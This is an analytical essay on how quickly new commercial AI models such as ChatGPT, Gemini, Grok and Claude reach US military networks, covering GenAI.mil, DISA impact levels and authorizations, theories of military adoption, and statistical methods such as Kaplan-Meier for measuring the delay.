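# How long new commercial AI models take to reach military use

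## What has to happen before defense staff can use a new commercial AI model?

Private companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and the United States military buys access to them much as any large customer would. But it cannot start using a new system on the day of its public release. Defense staff work on government networks with strict rules about which data may go where, so companies and officials must first agree on terms, install a copy on approved computers and accept the security risks. Since December 2025, staff have usually found these systems on GenAI.mil, a website through which the Pentagon offers commercial AI to its more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors.

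In September 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), that lets officials use "Department of War" as a secondary title for the Department of Defense in correspondence, ceremonies and non-statutory documents. The legal name remains the Department of Defense unless Congress changes it. The House of Representatives voted for the change in July 2026, but the Senate had not yet approved its own version of the bill when Freking (2026) reported the vote in *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming*.

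### Models and their versions

The systems in question are frontier models, a term Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, uses for the most advanced and capable large-scale models available. The four families that matter most to the Pentagon are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT (which powers ChatGPT), Google's Gemini, and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, although the Pentagon now names Grok's supplier as Starshield AI.

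A name like "Gemini" covers a series of different models. Companies release new versions every few months, some of them large improvements and others modest, and retire older ones. Knowing that a major in Hawaii can use "Gemini" is therefore not very informative unless you also know which version.

A model's release is the day the company first opens it to the general public or to paying commercial customers. From then on, anyone with an account can send it questions over the internet and get answers back, while the model itself runs in the company's data centers. The company can easily distribute a new version by changing what runs on its own machines, but every question a user types leaves the user's building.

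### Why the public version will not do

The Pentagon keeps information of different sensitivity on different networks. Everyday work runs on the NIPRNet (Non-secure Internet Protocol Router Network), which Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the unclassified internet for the military in *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. Secret information travels on the SIPRNet (Secret Internet Protocol Router Network). Top-secret work has its own networks, and the intelligence agencies supply approved cloud services for it.

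A staff officer can reach the open internet from the NIPRNet, so she may be able to open a public chatbot, but much of the information she works with is controlled unclassified information, or CUI, which she can't put into it. CUI is not secret, but a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard it. Pasting a CUI document into a public chatbot sends it to a company's servers. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a defense official described CUI as "stuff that cannot be on a commercial model" and said the department has to build a separate environment for it.

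On the SIPRNet there is also a physical obstacle. A system is air-gapped when it has no connection to the public internet or to less protected networks, so new software enters only through a controlled transfer. People also use the term loosely for classified clouds, which do connect to the classified network they serve. In either case, a company cannot replace the model overnight from its own offices, as it can for the public. Someone has to bring a copy of the model inside and run it on chips that are already there.

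Classified work adds another difficulty because intelligence agencies and the military divide secrets into compartments and give people access only to what they need to know. Fortune (2026) reported a concern that an AI assistant that had taken in an agency's files would carry secrets from one compartment to another. The concern is greatest for a model that trains on secret data or can search all of it. A model that only answers the question it is given and keeps nothing afterward poses much less risk.

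### Impact Levels and the Authorization to Operate

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which oversees security approval for the Pentagon's cloud services, sorts those services into Impact Levels (ILs) by the sensitivity of the data they may hold and the harm a breach would cause. For the levels up to secret, the table draws on DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

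| Level | Data | How defense staff connect |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and some low-sensitivity unclassified data | Public internet |
| IL4 | CUI | Mainly the NIPRNet, through approved gateways |
| IL5 | CUI that needs stronger protection, and unclassified national security data | Mainly the NIPRNet, through approved gateways |
| IL6 | Classified information up to secret | Private SIPRNet connections or other approved circuits |
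| IL7 | Information above secret | Separate, more highly classified networks |

For frontier models, the levels that matter are IL5, IL6 and IL7. GenAI.mil operates at IL5, but that clearance does not cover all unclassified data. Navy guidance permits controlled unclassified information (CUI) on the platform but forbids personally identifiable information and protected health information, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). At IL6, the cloud provider must run the whole service on dedicated infrastructure, separate from its other customers, even though DISA expects the result to be an exact or close copy of the commercial product.

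DISA's guide doesn't define IL7. It covers information only up to secret and leaves anything higher to other policies. The Pentagon still uses the term in press releases, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. Outsiders can therefore check a company's claim against the guide's requirements for IL5 or IL6, but not for IL7.

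Accreditation, the formal approval to handle data at a given level, normally takes two decisions by different people. DISA makes the first, on the cloud service. Some part of the Pentagon must sponsor the service, and an independent assessor tests it against the requirements of FedRAMP, the government-wide program for vetting cloud products, and the military's additional controls. If DISA's authorizing official accepts the remaining risk, the service receives a provisional authorization, which covers only that service and not the company that sells it.

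An authorizing official in the organization that wants to use the service then reviews the specific data and use, accepts the risk and signs an Authorization to Operate (ATO). An ATO permits use only in the part of the department whose official signed it. For a service meant for the whole department, DISA can arrange an enterprise ATO that other components can reuse without a fresh assessment.

Under these rules, an application such as a chatbot inherits much of the security of the approved cloud it runs on, but it still needs its own approval.

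### The companies in between

Few AI labs own data centers that meet these requirements, so cloud companies supply them. Microsoft runs a cloud for secret data in three regions more than 500 miles apart. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes a direct connection to the SIPRNet and a workforce of cleared US citizens. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says military customers who build on its cloud can reuse its DISA authorization to shorten their own work. Google makes a frontier model and also owns a cloud, which presumably removes one partner from the negotiation. DISA has granted that cloud an IL5 provisional authorization, according to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*.

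Integrators are firms that build a model into a larger piece of software. The important one here is Palantir, whose Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders manage targets. Breaking Defense reported that Claude was already in use on classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit. An officer using Maven would use Claude through Palantir's software, perhaps without ever opening a chat window. Under DISA's rules, if one company's application runs on a second company's platform in a third company's data center, the requirements apply to all three, and the firm that holds the Pentagon contract is responsible for the whole stack.

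AI labs adapt their models or products for government customers, as with Claude Gov, ChatGPT Mil, Gemini for Government and Grok for Government. These versions may differ from the commercial ones mostly in where they run and how data is handled. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI promised a custom version of ChatGPT that would run in authorized government cloud infrastructure, with data that stays in the government environment and is not used to train its public or commercial models. OpenAI had earlier brought its government work, including a product called ChatGPT Gov, under a single initiative, OpenAI for Government.

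A government version can also get features later than the public one. ChatGPT Mil launched with chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (versions of the chatbot that users set up for particular tasks), and the Department of War promised more features later. The department announced the product's name and accreditation level but no model version.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is the central body on the Pentagon's side. It signed contracts with the AI companies in 2025 and runs GenAI.mil. It also teaches people to use the tools. In July 2026, an Air Force captain from the office trained sailors at Pearl Harbor to build AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in several steps.

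### From release day to a staff officer's screen

Suppose a company releases a model called Heron 3 on March 1. That evening, a major on the logistics staff of a combatant command, a headquarters that directs American forces in a region or for a function, tries it on her own phone. It seems good at reconciling supply reports with maintenance reports, the dull part of her job. She cannot give it the real reports because they are controlled unclassified information (CUI).

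The company's government sales team talks to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Even if a contract already exists, the two sides must agree on what this product will include and what the military may do with it. Talks can fail at this stage. Vincent reports that plans to add Claude to GenAI.mil broke down because Anthropic insisted on limits concerning mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons.

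If the parties agree, engineers put a copy of Heron 3 in a cloud that holds an IL5 authorization. They need enough chips to serve a very large number of users, and they build what officials call the environment around the model: accounts, a record of each user's security conditions, and the data the model may draw on. A former defense official who took part in such testing told Nextgov that it was "arduous". The official said that while DISA builds the environment, the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways attackers could break in or the model could get out.

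Once an authorizing official has signed, the CDAO can switch Heron 3 on, and the major will find it beside the other models when she logs in to GenAI.mil at her work computer. She may doubt that it is genuine. Lopez (2025) reports in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* that when GenAI.mil first appeared, with Gemini as its only model, several Pentagon employees got a pop-up invitation and some suspected a cybersecurity test. By September 2026 staff could choose among Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, which Lopez presented in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion".

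As in February, she cannot use Heron 3 for secret work. First, someone must install another copy in an IL6 cloud, where cleared staff can maintain it, and another official must accept the risk of using it with secret data. Top-secret networks require another installation and another risk acceptance. If she wants to use Heron 3 inside Maven, Palantir's engineers have to connect it and check that Maven still works properly. By then, Heron's developer may well have released Heron 4.

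Public announcements do not always make clear which of these stages a model has reached. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense described their AI as "now approved" for IL6 and IL7 networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says only that the companies had entered into agreements and would provide resources to deploy their products. Some still had to finalize the details, and the department gave no date for when staff could log in, so users of the SIPRNet may have had nothing new to use that day.

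ChatGPT Mil is the real-world counterpart of Heron 3 on the unclassified side. OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that it was bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil. In June one of its officials expected the launch in early July, but staff got access on 31 August, nearly seven months after the announcement. This example covers one product on one network, and the delay is measured from an announcement rather than a model's release. Some analysts hold that organizational, legal and technical barriers keep militaries from gaining much from new AI for years, however fast the models improve.

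## Why would a military be expected to adopt AI slowly?

Some analysts expect militaries to benefit slowly from new AI. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, expects that without deliberate reform "slow uptake will be the norm" in an organization as large as the American military, especially while no catastrophic threat is near.

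The idea that better models would do little to speed up adoption comes from outside military studies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its transformative effects on the economy and society to take decades. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say they expect slow impacts "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". Neither they nor Steckler estimates how long a staff officer would wait for a new chatbot, so the claim has to be made more specific before anyone can check it against dates.

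### Cheap software, costly reorganization

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, developed adoption-capacity theory well before chatbots. It holds that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much money it takes and how much the organization has to change. Financial factors include the cost of each unit and whether the technology has a commercial market, because companies seeking customers usually spread a technology faster than defense programs do. Organizational factors include whether the innovation disrupts what the military sees as its main task and whether it threatens the standing of the people at the top, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

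The aircraft carrier is his standard example. Britain's navy invented it in 1918, but the British were the best in the world with battleships and first thought of carrier planes as spotters for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies had invested less in battleships and worked out that a carrier could be a mobile airfield with its own striking power.

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) applied the theory to AI and found that some uses would be easier to adopt than others. A trained model is software, which generally spreads more easily than hardware, and commercial demand pays for much of its development. Horowitz thought Project Maven, the Pentagon program to analyze drone video with image recognition, was comparatively easy to adopt because faster processing of footage threatens no high-status job and leaves the services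 working much as before. Resistance grows when the best use of AI would require a different kind of force. For example, the military never funded production of the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on carriers by itself, and Horowitz blames bureaucratic politics.

On this theory, a military should adopt a chatbot for staff work fairly quickly but take much longer to redesign a headquarters around it. Horowitz was writing about narrow systems, each built for one task, and mainly about which countries would pull ahead. A general-purpose model that drafts plans or proposes targets could unsettle more senior people than a video classifier does, so I expect it to meet more resistance.

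### Why one dynamo does not count

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024) that inventing a technology matters less to a country's power than spreading it across many industries, and he expects that spread to take decades for AI. The United States did not make the most sophisticated machinery of the late nineteenth century, for example, but by 1907 it had more than twice as much machine horsepower per manufacturing worker as Britain or Germany.

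That argument is about economies. In his 2023 Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding said it had "less bearing" on other ways AI could affect national security, and that a focus on invention may be right for military power. He added that a military can be the first to field an advanced system and still be slow to spread it through its branches.

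*Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) argues that militaries are slow to adopt general-purpose technologies. These have uses in almost every activity but pay off fully only after people have developed complementary inventions, learned new skills and reorganized their work. The electric dynamo dates from 1866, yet even the leading militaries did not widely adopt the key electrical innovations the paper traces until shortly before the First World War. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Skills were also scarce, and an Army electrician-sergeant earned about $40 a month when a civilian with similar abilities earned about $100.

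Ding and Dafoe conclude that a military that buys a single dynamo has not adopted electricity in any meaningful sense. Submarines had far fewer uses than electricity and spread faster. The US Navy introduced the first modern one in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets. If military adoption of AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, it could take until around the 2050s.

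They acknowledge the limits of a single historical case, and the comparison with electricity may exaggerate the delay. Electricity needed generators and wiring on every ship, whereas a language model can reach a staff officer through an existing computer. A model that writes software might also do some of the work of connecting itself to other systems. The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly.

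Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits language models better because it allows for instant access. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the path of a technology into four stages: methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. For example, a lab trains a language model, a company builds a coding tool on it, individuals start making simple apps, and eventually organizations and laws change. A company can now release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people almost at once, but "deployment is not diffusion", as Narayanan and Kapoor write in the guide. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of its users used one on any given day.

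### Eight barriers, seen through drones

Steckler adds military detail that the broader theories lack. He interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defense companies and universities, and drew on his own service in a squadron that paired Apache helicopters with drones. His case study is autonomous drones, which can navigate and make decisions without a human controller. He sorts the obstacles to adoption into eight overlapping groups.

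| Barrier | One of Steckler's examples |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that run on small onboard chips perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. |
| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing Apaches with the aging Shadow drone until 2025, although some units were leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed. |
| Bureaucratic processes | The Replicator program promised thousands of drones and other autonomous systems within two years and delivered hundreds of drones. |
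| Political obstacles | Congressional committees have repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drones. |
| Industrial challenges | American drone production relies on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. |
| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout unmanned helicopter flew a year after its 2012 contract, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. |
| Integration complexities | During the 2024 fighting with Yemen's Houthis, a warship captain delayed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. |
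| Oversight constraints | Pilots recall waiting five minutes for clearance to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. |

These are well-informed examples, but they don't show how often programs run late, and Steckler chose drones partly because they are among the hardest cases. Some of his own evidence shows faster adoption. SpektreWorks, with perhaps fifteen employees, won a contract for the LUCAS attack drone in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. Ukraine cut its testing and approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Its drones are cheap enough to throw away and its survival is at stake, so the length of the delay seems to depend heavily on price and urgency.

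Steckler concedes that software-only tools are simpler to build and scale, since they don't need parts such as non-Chinese batteries. They also cost less to test, and he expects much lighter oversight of tools that cannot kill anyone. According to Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons, expects cyberwarfare to adopt AI fastest because it takes place on computers and logistics do not slow it down.

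Adoption can also be slow because models still make things up, tests that resemble war are hard to design, new data centers take years to build, and people have to trust the tool. The warship captain is probably Steckler's most relevant example for commercial models, because the delay came after the software was ready to install.

### Reasons to expect a fast military

Narayanan and Kapoor did not extend their argument to armed forces. Military AI, they write, has "unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis". Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, quotes that passage and argues that those dynamics make military adoption faster than civilian adoption. Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, gives three reasons:

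- Competition rewards speed, because commanders must prepare for an enemy who may get there first.
- Other people bear much of the cost of failure. A company pays for its own bad software, but taxpayers pay for a failed weapon, and soldiers and civilians suffer the errors on the battlefield.
- Secrecy hides mistakes that a judge, a customer or a plaintiff would expose in civilian life.

Militaries face real competitive pressure to adopt AI, but an order to hurry does not guarantee speed. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy tells officials that "speed wins" and says that exercises that fail to make meaningful use of AI could lose funding. Replicator also had a deadline and backing from the top, which did not ensure speed. Steckler points out that units can still sideline a weapon after leaders order it into service.

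Sullivan's point about costs helps explain why the Pentagon could sign contracts worth up to $200 million each with four competing AI companies in 2025. But an institution that does not pay for its failures also has less reason to abandon them, which may be part of why the Army kept the Shadow for so long. The ship's captain and crew, by contrast, would have suffered the consequences if the AI update had failed in combat. Sullivan's incentives mostly affect the people who buy AI, while several of Steckler's barriers affect the people who have to use it.

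Secrecy delays a new model's arrival in the military because it requires separate networks, installations and approvals. Once the military is using the model, however, secrecy shields it from outside criticism.

Some of Sullivan's evidence concerns access, such as the millions of people who can log in to GenAI.mil. He also notes that American forces reportedly used Claude at the start of operations against Iran, less than 24 hours after the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a national security risk. That is good evidence that Claude was already part of military work, but not of how long it took to reach military use. His strongest case is Israel, where AI tools raised the number of targets the military identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. But those were specialized targeting systems used during a war, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a peacetime headquarters adopts a commercial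 model.

Sullivan's comparison with civilian life is also shaky. He uses health care as the example of a cautious industry, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which most American doctors reported using AI. Much of that use was for mundane tasks such as transcribing dictated notes, and only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. How quickly medicine seems to have adopted AI therefore depends on whether we count any use or only changes in how doctors diagnose, and Sullivan does not apply one measure to both sectors. Even if armies do move faster than hospitals, they could still take years to adopt AI.

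### Two versions of the claim, and what would count against them

The claim that militaries integrate AI slowly can mean that even access takes years, or that access is quick but the military benefit comes slowly. The first, stronger claim seems plausible because of weapons programs such as THAAD, a missile defense system that the Pentagon contracted for in 1992 and first fielded in 2008. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning supports only the weaker claim, as does Horowitz's theory when the technology is cheap commercial software. Steckler's concession about software also favors the weaker claim.

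The thresholds in the table below are a judgment, since none of these writers sets any for commercial models. "Years" should mean at least two years. At the pace of commercial releases, defense staff who wait six months or less would have models fairly close to those the public is using.

| Stage | Would support the claim | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Access: staff can log in to the model | Two years or more after public release | Six months or less, over several releases |
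| Accreditation: an official approves the system for certain data | Every new model waits a year or more for fresh approval | Later models reuse an existing approval and follow within weeks |
| Mission use: the model helps with a real operation | Only trials, two years after staff gain access | Regular use in operations within a year |
| Reorganization: the military changes jobs, training or doctrine around AI | The same jobs and procedures after five years, with a chatbot added | Smaller staffs, new specialties or measurably better results within two or three years |

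Access and accreditation test the strong version of the expectation that a military will adopt AI slowly. For accreditation, the second and third models on a network are more informative than the first. If the first takes 18 months and its successor takes one month, most of the initial delay happens only once. If both take 18 months, the military will stay behind for as long as companies keep releasing models.

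Quick use in a mission would be hard to reconcile with the strong version but would count only slightly against the weak one, because a single operation, like a single dynamo, could come long before widespread adoption. A news report of a model in an operation also shows only that use had begun by then, and because of classification, a lack of reports is poor evidence that nobody was using it.

The record so far is too short to cover a reorganization. GenAI.mil is only a year old, and even a fast organization might not have changed its structure by now. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16s, a proven aircraft, to Ukraine, a country fighting for its survival. The first jets arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently. The Army, under less pressure, took twelve years to replace its fitness test.

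The weak version may also be impossible to disprove, since its defenders can dismiss any quick success as mere deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their thesis strikes many readers as "almost tautological". Steckler accepts that AI has greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran, but he doesn't consider this transformative, because it brought no strategic success and did not change how America fights. That standard is fair for judging whether AI has transformed the military, but too strict for judging whether it has helped. If a targeting staff can do the same work with far fewer people, the military has gained something even if the war goes badly. A better test would compare units that use the models with similar units that don't, on a task both already had, and measure time, staffing and errors. If the units with the models did much better across many kinds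 of work, that would count against the weak version, even before any new doctrine appeared.

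## How should the delay be measured?

Thresholds such as six months or two years are only useful if everyone counts between the same two events. People often repeat that medical research takes 17 years to reach patients, but *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) points out that three studies reached that figure by measuring different parts of the process. One measured the time from original research to its use by doctors, and another the time from a drug's discovery to its sale. The review found 23 papers on delays in health research, few of which could be compared.

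The delay for ChatGPT Mil also depends on the starting date. It is 203 days counted from OpenAI's announcement but zero counted from the launch of the government version, because staff got access that day. Outsiders can't count from the public release of the underlying model, because the Pentagon didn't say which version it was.

### When the clock starts

Companies sometimes let selected customers try a model before anyone else can buy it. These previews are a poor starting point for measuring the delay, because outsiders may never learn their dates and the models may still change before release.

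Public release is the best default starting point. Anyone can check it against the company's dated release notes, as long as the notes give the exact version. A model that any paying customer can use counts as released, even if the company calls it a "preview". The 30-day rule also starts at public release. In the January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the CDAO to arrange with vendors for the latest models "to be deployed within 30 days of public release".

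Measuring the delay from the release of the government version understates how long the vendor took. If a company spent a year adapting a model and then delivered it overnight, the measured delay would be one day. The government version's release date is still worth recording, along with a company notice that names the version and the network, because it helps separate the company's part of the delay from the government's.

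### When the clock stops

| Event | What counts | Evidence needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The company or the Pentagon says a model is coming | A dated statement | None |
| Contract | Both sides sign an agreement to supply it | An award notice or the contract itself | None |
| Accreditation | An official authorizes a named service for a given level and organization | The signed authorization, or an official statement with the date | Stops the accreditation clock |
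| First login | Ordinary staff, not testers, can use the model for their work | A launch notice from whoever runs the network, ideally with a user's account | Stops the access clock |
| Broad access | Everyone eligible on the network can log in without an invitation | A notice to the whole organization | Recorded beside first login if the rollout comes in waves |
| First mission use | The model helps with an actual operation, or with the intelligence and planning work behind one | A dated account that names the model and the operation | Stops the mission clock |

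Announcement dates are a poor measure of when a model reaches military use, because announcements often make a product sound available before it is. OpenAI's web summary of its February 2026 news used the word "deployment" for a product that nobody on GenAI.mil could open. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported a launch date that passed without a launch. Contract dates are also unreliable, since a contract gives the military the right to use a product that engineers may not have installed.

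The signing of an authorization is a firmer event, but each authorization covers only one computing environment. According to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), approval on the Army's enterprise network does not carry over to its computers in the field, which need a separate assessment. Public statements also often omit the signing date. When ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil, Vincent could tell from the Pentagon's press releases that both had cleared IL5, but not when. The approvals could have been signed on 31 August 2026 or months earlier.

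Availability, accreditation and mission use need separate dates because none of them implies the others. A service can hold an authorization for weeks while engineers are still setting up accounts. Staff can have access to a model but use it only to fill out travel forms. A model can also reach a mission by another route, as Claude did, so anyone who looked only at GenAI.mil would wrongly conclude that the military did not have it yet.

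### The formulas

All the lags count from the model's public release, and each applies to one model on one network:

- Access lag = date of availability − date of release
- Accreditation lag = date of accreditation − date of release
- Mission lag = date of first documented mission use − date of release

Suppose a hypothetical model, Heron 3, is released on March 1. An official authorizes it at IL5 on March 28, the first ordinary staff log in on April 20, and everyone on the NIPRNet has it by June 1. Its accreditation lag is 27 days, and its access lag is 50 days, or 92 days if measured to broad access. Hegseth's memo does not define "deployed", so an official could count the March 28 authorization and report that the Pentagon met the 30-day rule, while an officer still without an account could reasonably disagree.

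If ordinary staff could use a model before the public, the access lag would be negative. Testing before release doesn't count as access, because testers are not using the model for their normal work. When officials treat a new model as an update to a service they have already approved, the approval predates the model, and the formula would give a meaningless negative accreditation lag. It is better to write "inherited" and give the date of the original approval.

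Courtney's figure for authorizations in the Army, Navy and Air Force, three to six months or longer, is the length of the approval process, which presumably begins when a program submits its paperwork. The accreditation lag also includes the time between a model's release and that submission, so if a program submits a month after release, the lag is a month longer.

The lag for a single model can be split into stages that add up to the total. Heron 3's 50-day lag consisted of 27 days until a signature and another 23 until the first logins. But medians from different sets of models don't add up this way. In medicine, one of the 17-year estimates came from adding the results of separate studies, one of which had estimated 6 to 13 years for its stage. Morris and colleagues found that accounting for this range changed the total to 17 to 23 years.

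A long lag is not always bad. Morris and colleagues note that some delay is necessary to make sure a medical treatment is safe. The same is true of a model that will handle secret data. The formulas measure how long staff waited but not how much of the wait was worthwhile.

### How a fast arrival can leave an old model

In the same memo, Hegseth complained that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". Access lag does not measure this, because it is fixed on the day a model arrives, while the model keeps getting older. Model age does:

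- Model age on a given day = that day − release date of the newest model that staff can use on the network that day

Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the public and the Department of War on the same day, 19 May 2026, according to *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), an essay published by the Washington think tank CNAS. The access lag for this model will therefore always be zero. But any network where it was still the newest model on 5 December 2026 would have a model age of 200 days on that date.

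Suppose a company releases a model every 90 days and each one reaches the network 30 days later. Each model is 30 days old when it arrives and 120 days old just before its successor arrives, so model age averages 75 days. Now suppose the Pentagon installs only every third release, again after exactly 30 days. Every model that arrives still meets the 30-day rule, but model age now climbs from 30 days to 300 and averages 165. The access lag is the same in both cases, but model age is higher in the second because two of every three releases never arrive.

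The age of the newest model on the military network can overstate the delay, because even a member of the public who gets each release at once would be using a model up to 90 days old. Subtracting the age of the newest public model corrects for this. If both models are 80 days old, the military is not behind.

Model age can also rise overnight. When the Pentagon ordered personnel to remove Anthropic's products, any system whose newest model was Claude was left with an older one. The newest model is also not necessarily the best. Google uses the "Flash" label for its faster, cheaper models, so adding one resets the age to zero even if staff are still waiting for the company's most capable model. It therefore makes sense to calculate model age separately for each company's top model as well as for the network as a whole.

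### Product names that hide the model

All of these formulas require the model's version, which a product name such as ChatGPT or Gemini for Government does not identify. For example, a hypothetical product called "Heron for Government" could launch on October 1 with Heron 2, a model from the previous year, when the public has been using Heron 3 since March. A reader of the press release might assume that the new product contained a new model. If the company later switched to Heron 3 without announcing it, the record would make the network look more outdated than it was.

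A product launch can still give a minimum lag when the model version is undisclosed. If the newest public model in the family came out 60 days earlier, the product's model is at least 60 days old, unless the government got an unreleased model. The launch gives no maximum, so the entry for the access lag should be "unknown", not the wait since the company's announcement, such as ChatGPT Mil's 203 days.

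### Models that have not arrived

The median delay among models that have already reached a network can understate the typical delay, because it leaves out models that have not arrived. Suppose six models matter, and four of them reached the network 0, 30, 150 and 300 days after release. The median for those four is 90 days, midway between 30 and 150. It leaves out the other two, which are still missing 200 and 400 days after their release.

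That is too short, because both missing models have already waited longer than 90 days. The third-shortest of the six waits is 150 days. The fourth-shortest is 300 days, or between 200 and 300 if the model that has waited 200 days so far reaches military use before then. The median of the six is halfway between these two waits, so it will be between 175 and 225 days.

Epidemiologists face the same bias when they study a disease that is still spreading, because people who take a long time to develop symptoms are missing from the early data. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park et al., 2024) cites an estimate of the average COVID-19 incubation period in early 2020 that rose from 3.49 to 4.69 days after correction. The uncorrected figure would have suggested that a 10-day quarantine was long enough to catch 99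 percent of cases, when 14 days were needed. The best protection against this bias is to list every model released in a period and follow each one forward, instead of starting from the models on the network and looking back.

Cancer researchers have a standard way to handle cases that are still open. In a trial, some patients are alive when the study ends, so nobody knows how long they will survive, but it would be wrong to throw them out. The Kaplan-Meier method, which Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain step by step, counts each patient for as long as researchers observed them. Here "survival" means that a model is still waiting. The formula is:

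S(tⱼ) = S(tⱼ₋₁) × (1 − dⱼ / nⱼ)

S(tⱼ) is the estimated share of models that have still not reached military use after day tⱼ, dⱼ is the number that reach it that day, and nⱼ is the number still under observation and waiting just before that day. The share starts at 1 and falls only when a model reaches military use.

| Days since release | What happens | Waiting just before | Calculation | Share still waiting |
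|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One arrives | 6 | 1 × 5/6 | 0.83 |
| 30 | One arrives | 5 | 5/6 × 4/5 | 0.67 |
| 150 | One arrives | 4 | 4/6 × 3/4 | 0.50 |
| 200 | One drops out of view, still waiting | 3 | No change | 0.50 |
| 300 | One arrives | 2 | 1/2 × 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 400 | One drops out of view, still waiting | 1 | No change | 0.25 |

The 200-day model leaves the count at day 200 because it is 200 days old today and its future is unknown. Its removal is why the arrival at day 300 cuts the share in half.

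The median is the time by which half the models have arrived. IBM's statistics software defines it as the first time the share of models yet to arrive falls to 0.5 or below, which here is 150 days. But the share stays at exactly 0.5 from day 150 to day 300, and GraphPad's *Median survival time* calls the median in such a case "not clearly defined". GraphPad's program uses the midpoint, 225 days, and so does the R software, according to R Documentation's *Quantiles from a survfit object*.

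The 90-day median for the models that have arrived also comes from a midpoint, so a fair comparison uses the same rule for both medians. Including the models still waiting raises the median from 30 days to 150 by IBM's rule, and from 90 to 225 by the midpoint rule. Leaving them out therefore understates the median delay by at least 120 days under either rule. IBM's rule is better for models because it always gives a wait that some model actually had.

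Six models are too few for a precise estimate. A rough 95 percent interval for the share of models still waiting after day 150 runs from 10 to 90 percent. The method also assumes that models arrive independently, which is probably untrue of two models from one company in one cloud. With so few cases, it is better to list every wait and treat the median as a summary, not as a forecast.

### Models that will never arrive

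It is harder to justify assuming that a model still waiting is as likely to arrive as any other that has waited as long. Clark and colleagues warn that the standard method fails when patients drop out because they are getting worse. Claude's absence from GenAI.mil raises the same problem. The Pentagon had designated Claude's maker a supply-chain risk, so Claude was not simply waiting to be added after ChatGPT. But a federal judge ruled the designation illegal in late August 2026, so Claude's exclusion was not clearly permanent either.

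Statisticians call an event that rules out the one they are waiting for a competing risk. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* gives the example of a patient in a heart disease trial who dies of cancer and so can no longer die of a heart attack. A ban similarly prevents a model from reaching military use. Suppose the Pentagon had banned the 200-day model in the example on day 200. Kaplan-Meier, which treats that model as merely unobserved, would still estimate that 75 percent of models arrive within 300 days. The right figure is four out of six, or 67 percent. This is the cumulative incidence, which *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* defines as the probability that the event happens by a given time without a competing event coming first.

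A company can also replace a model before the military installs it. If Heron 4 reaches the network and Heron 3 never does, the record should list Heron 3 as skipped. It should also give the date Heron 4 arrived, because a staff officer who wanted Heron 3 or something newer stopped waiting then.

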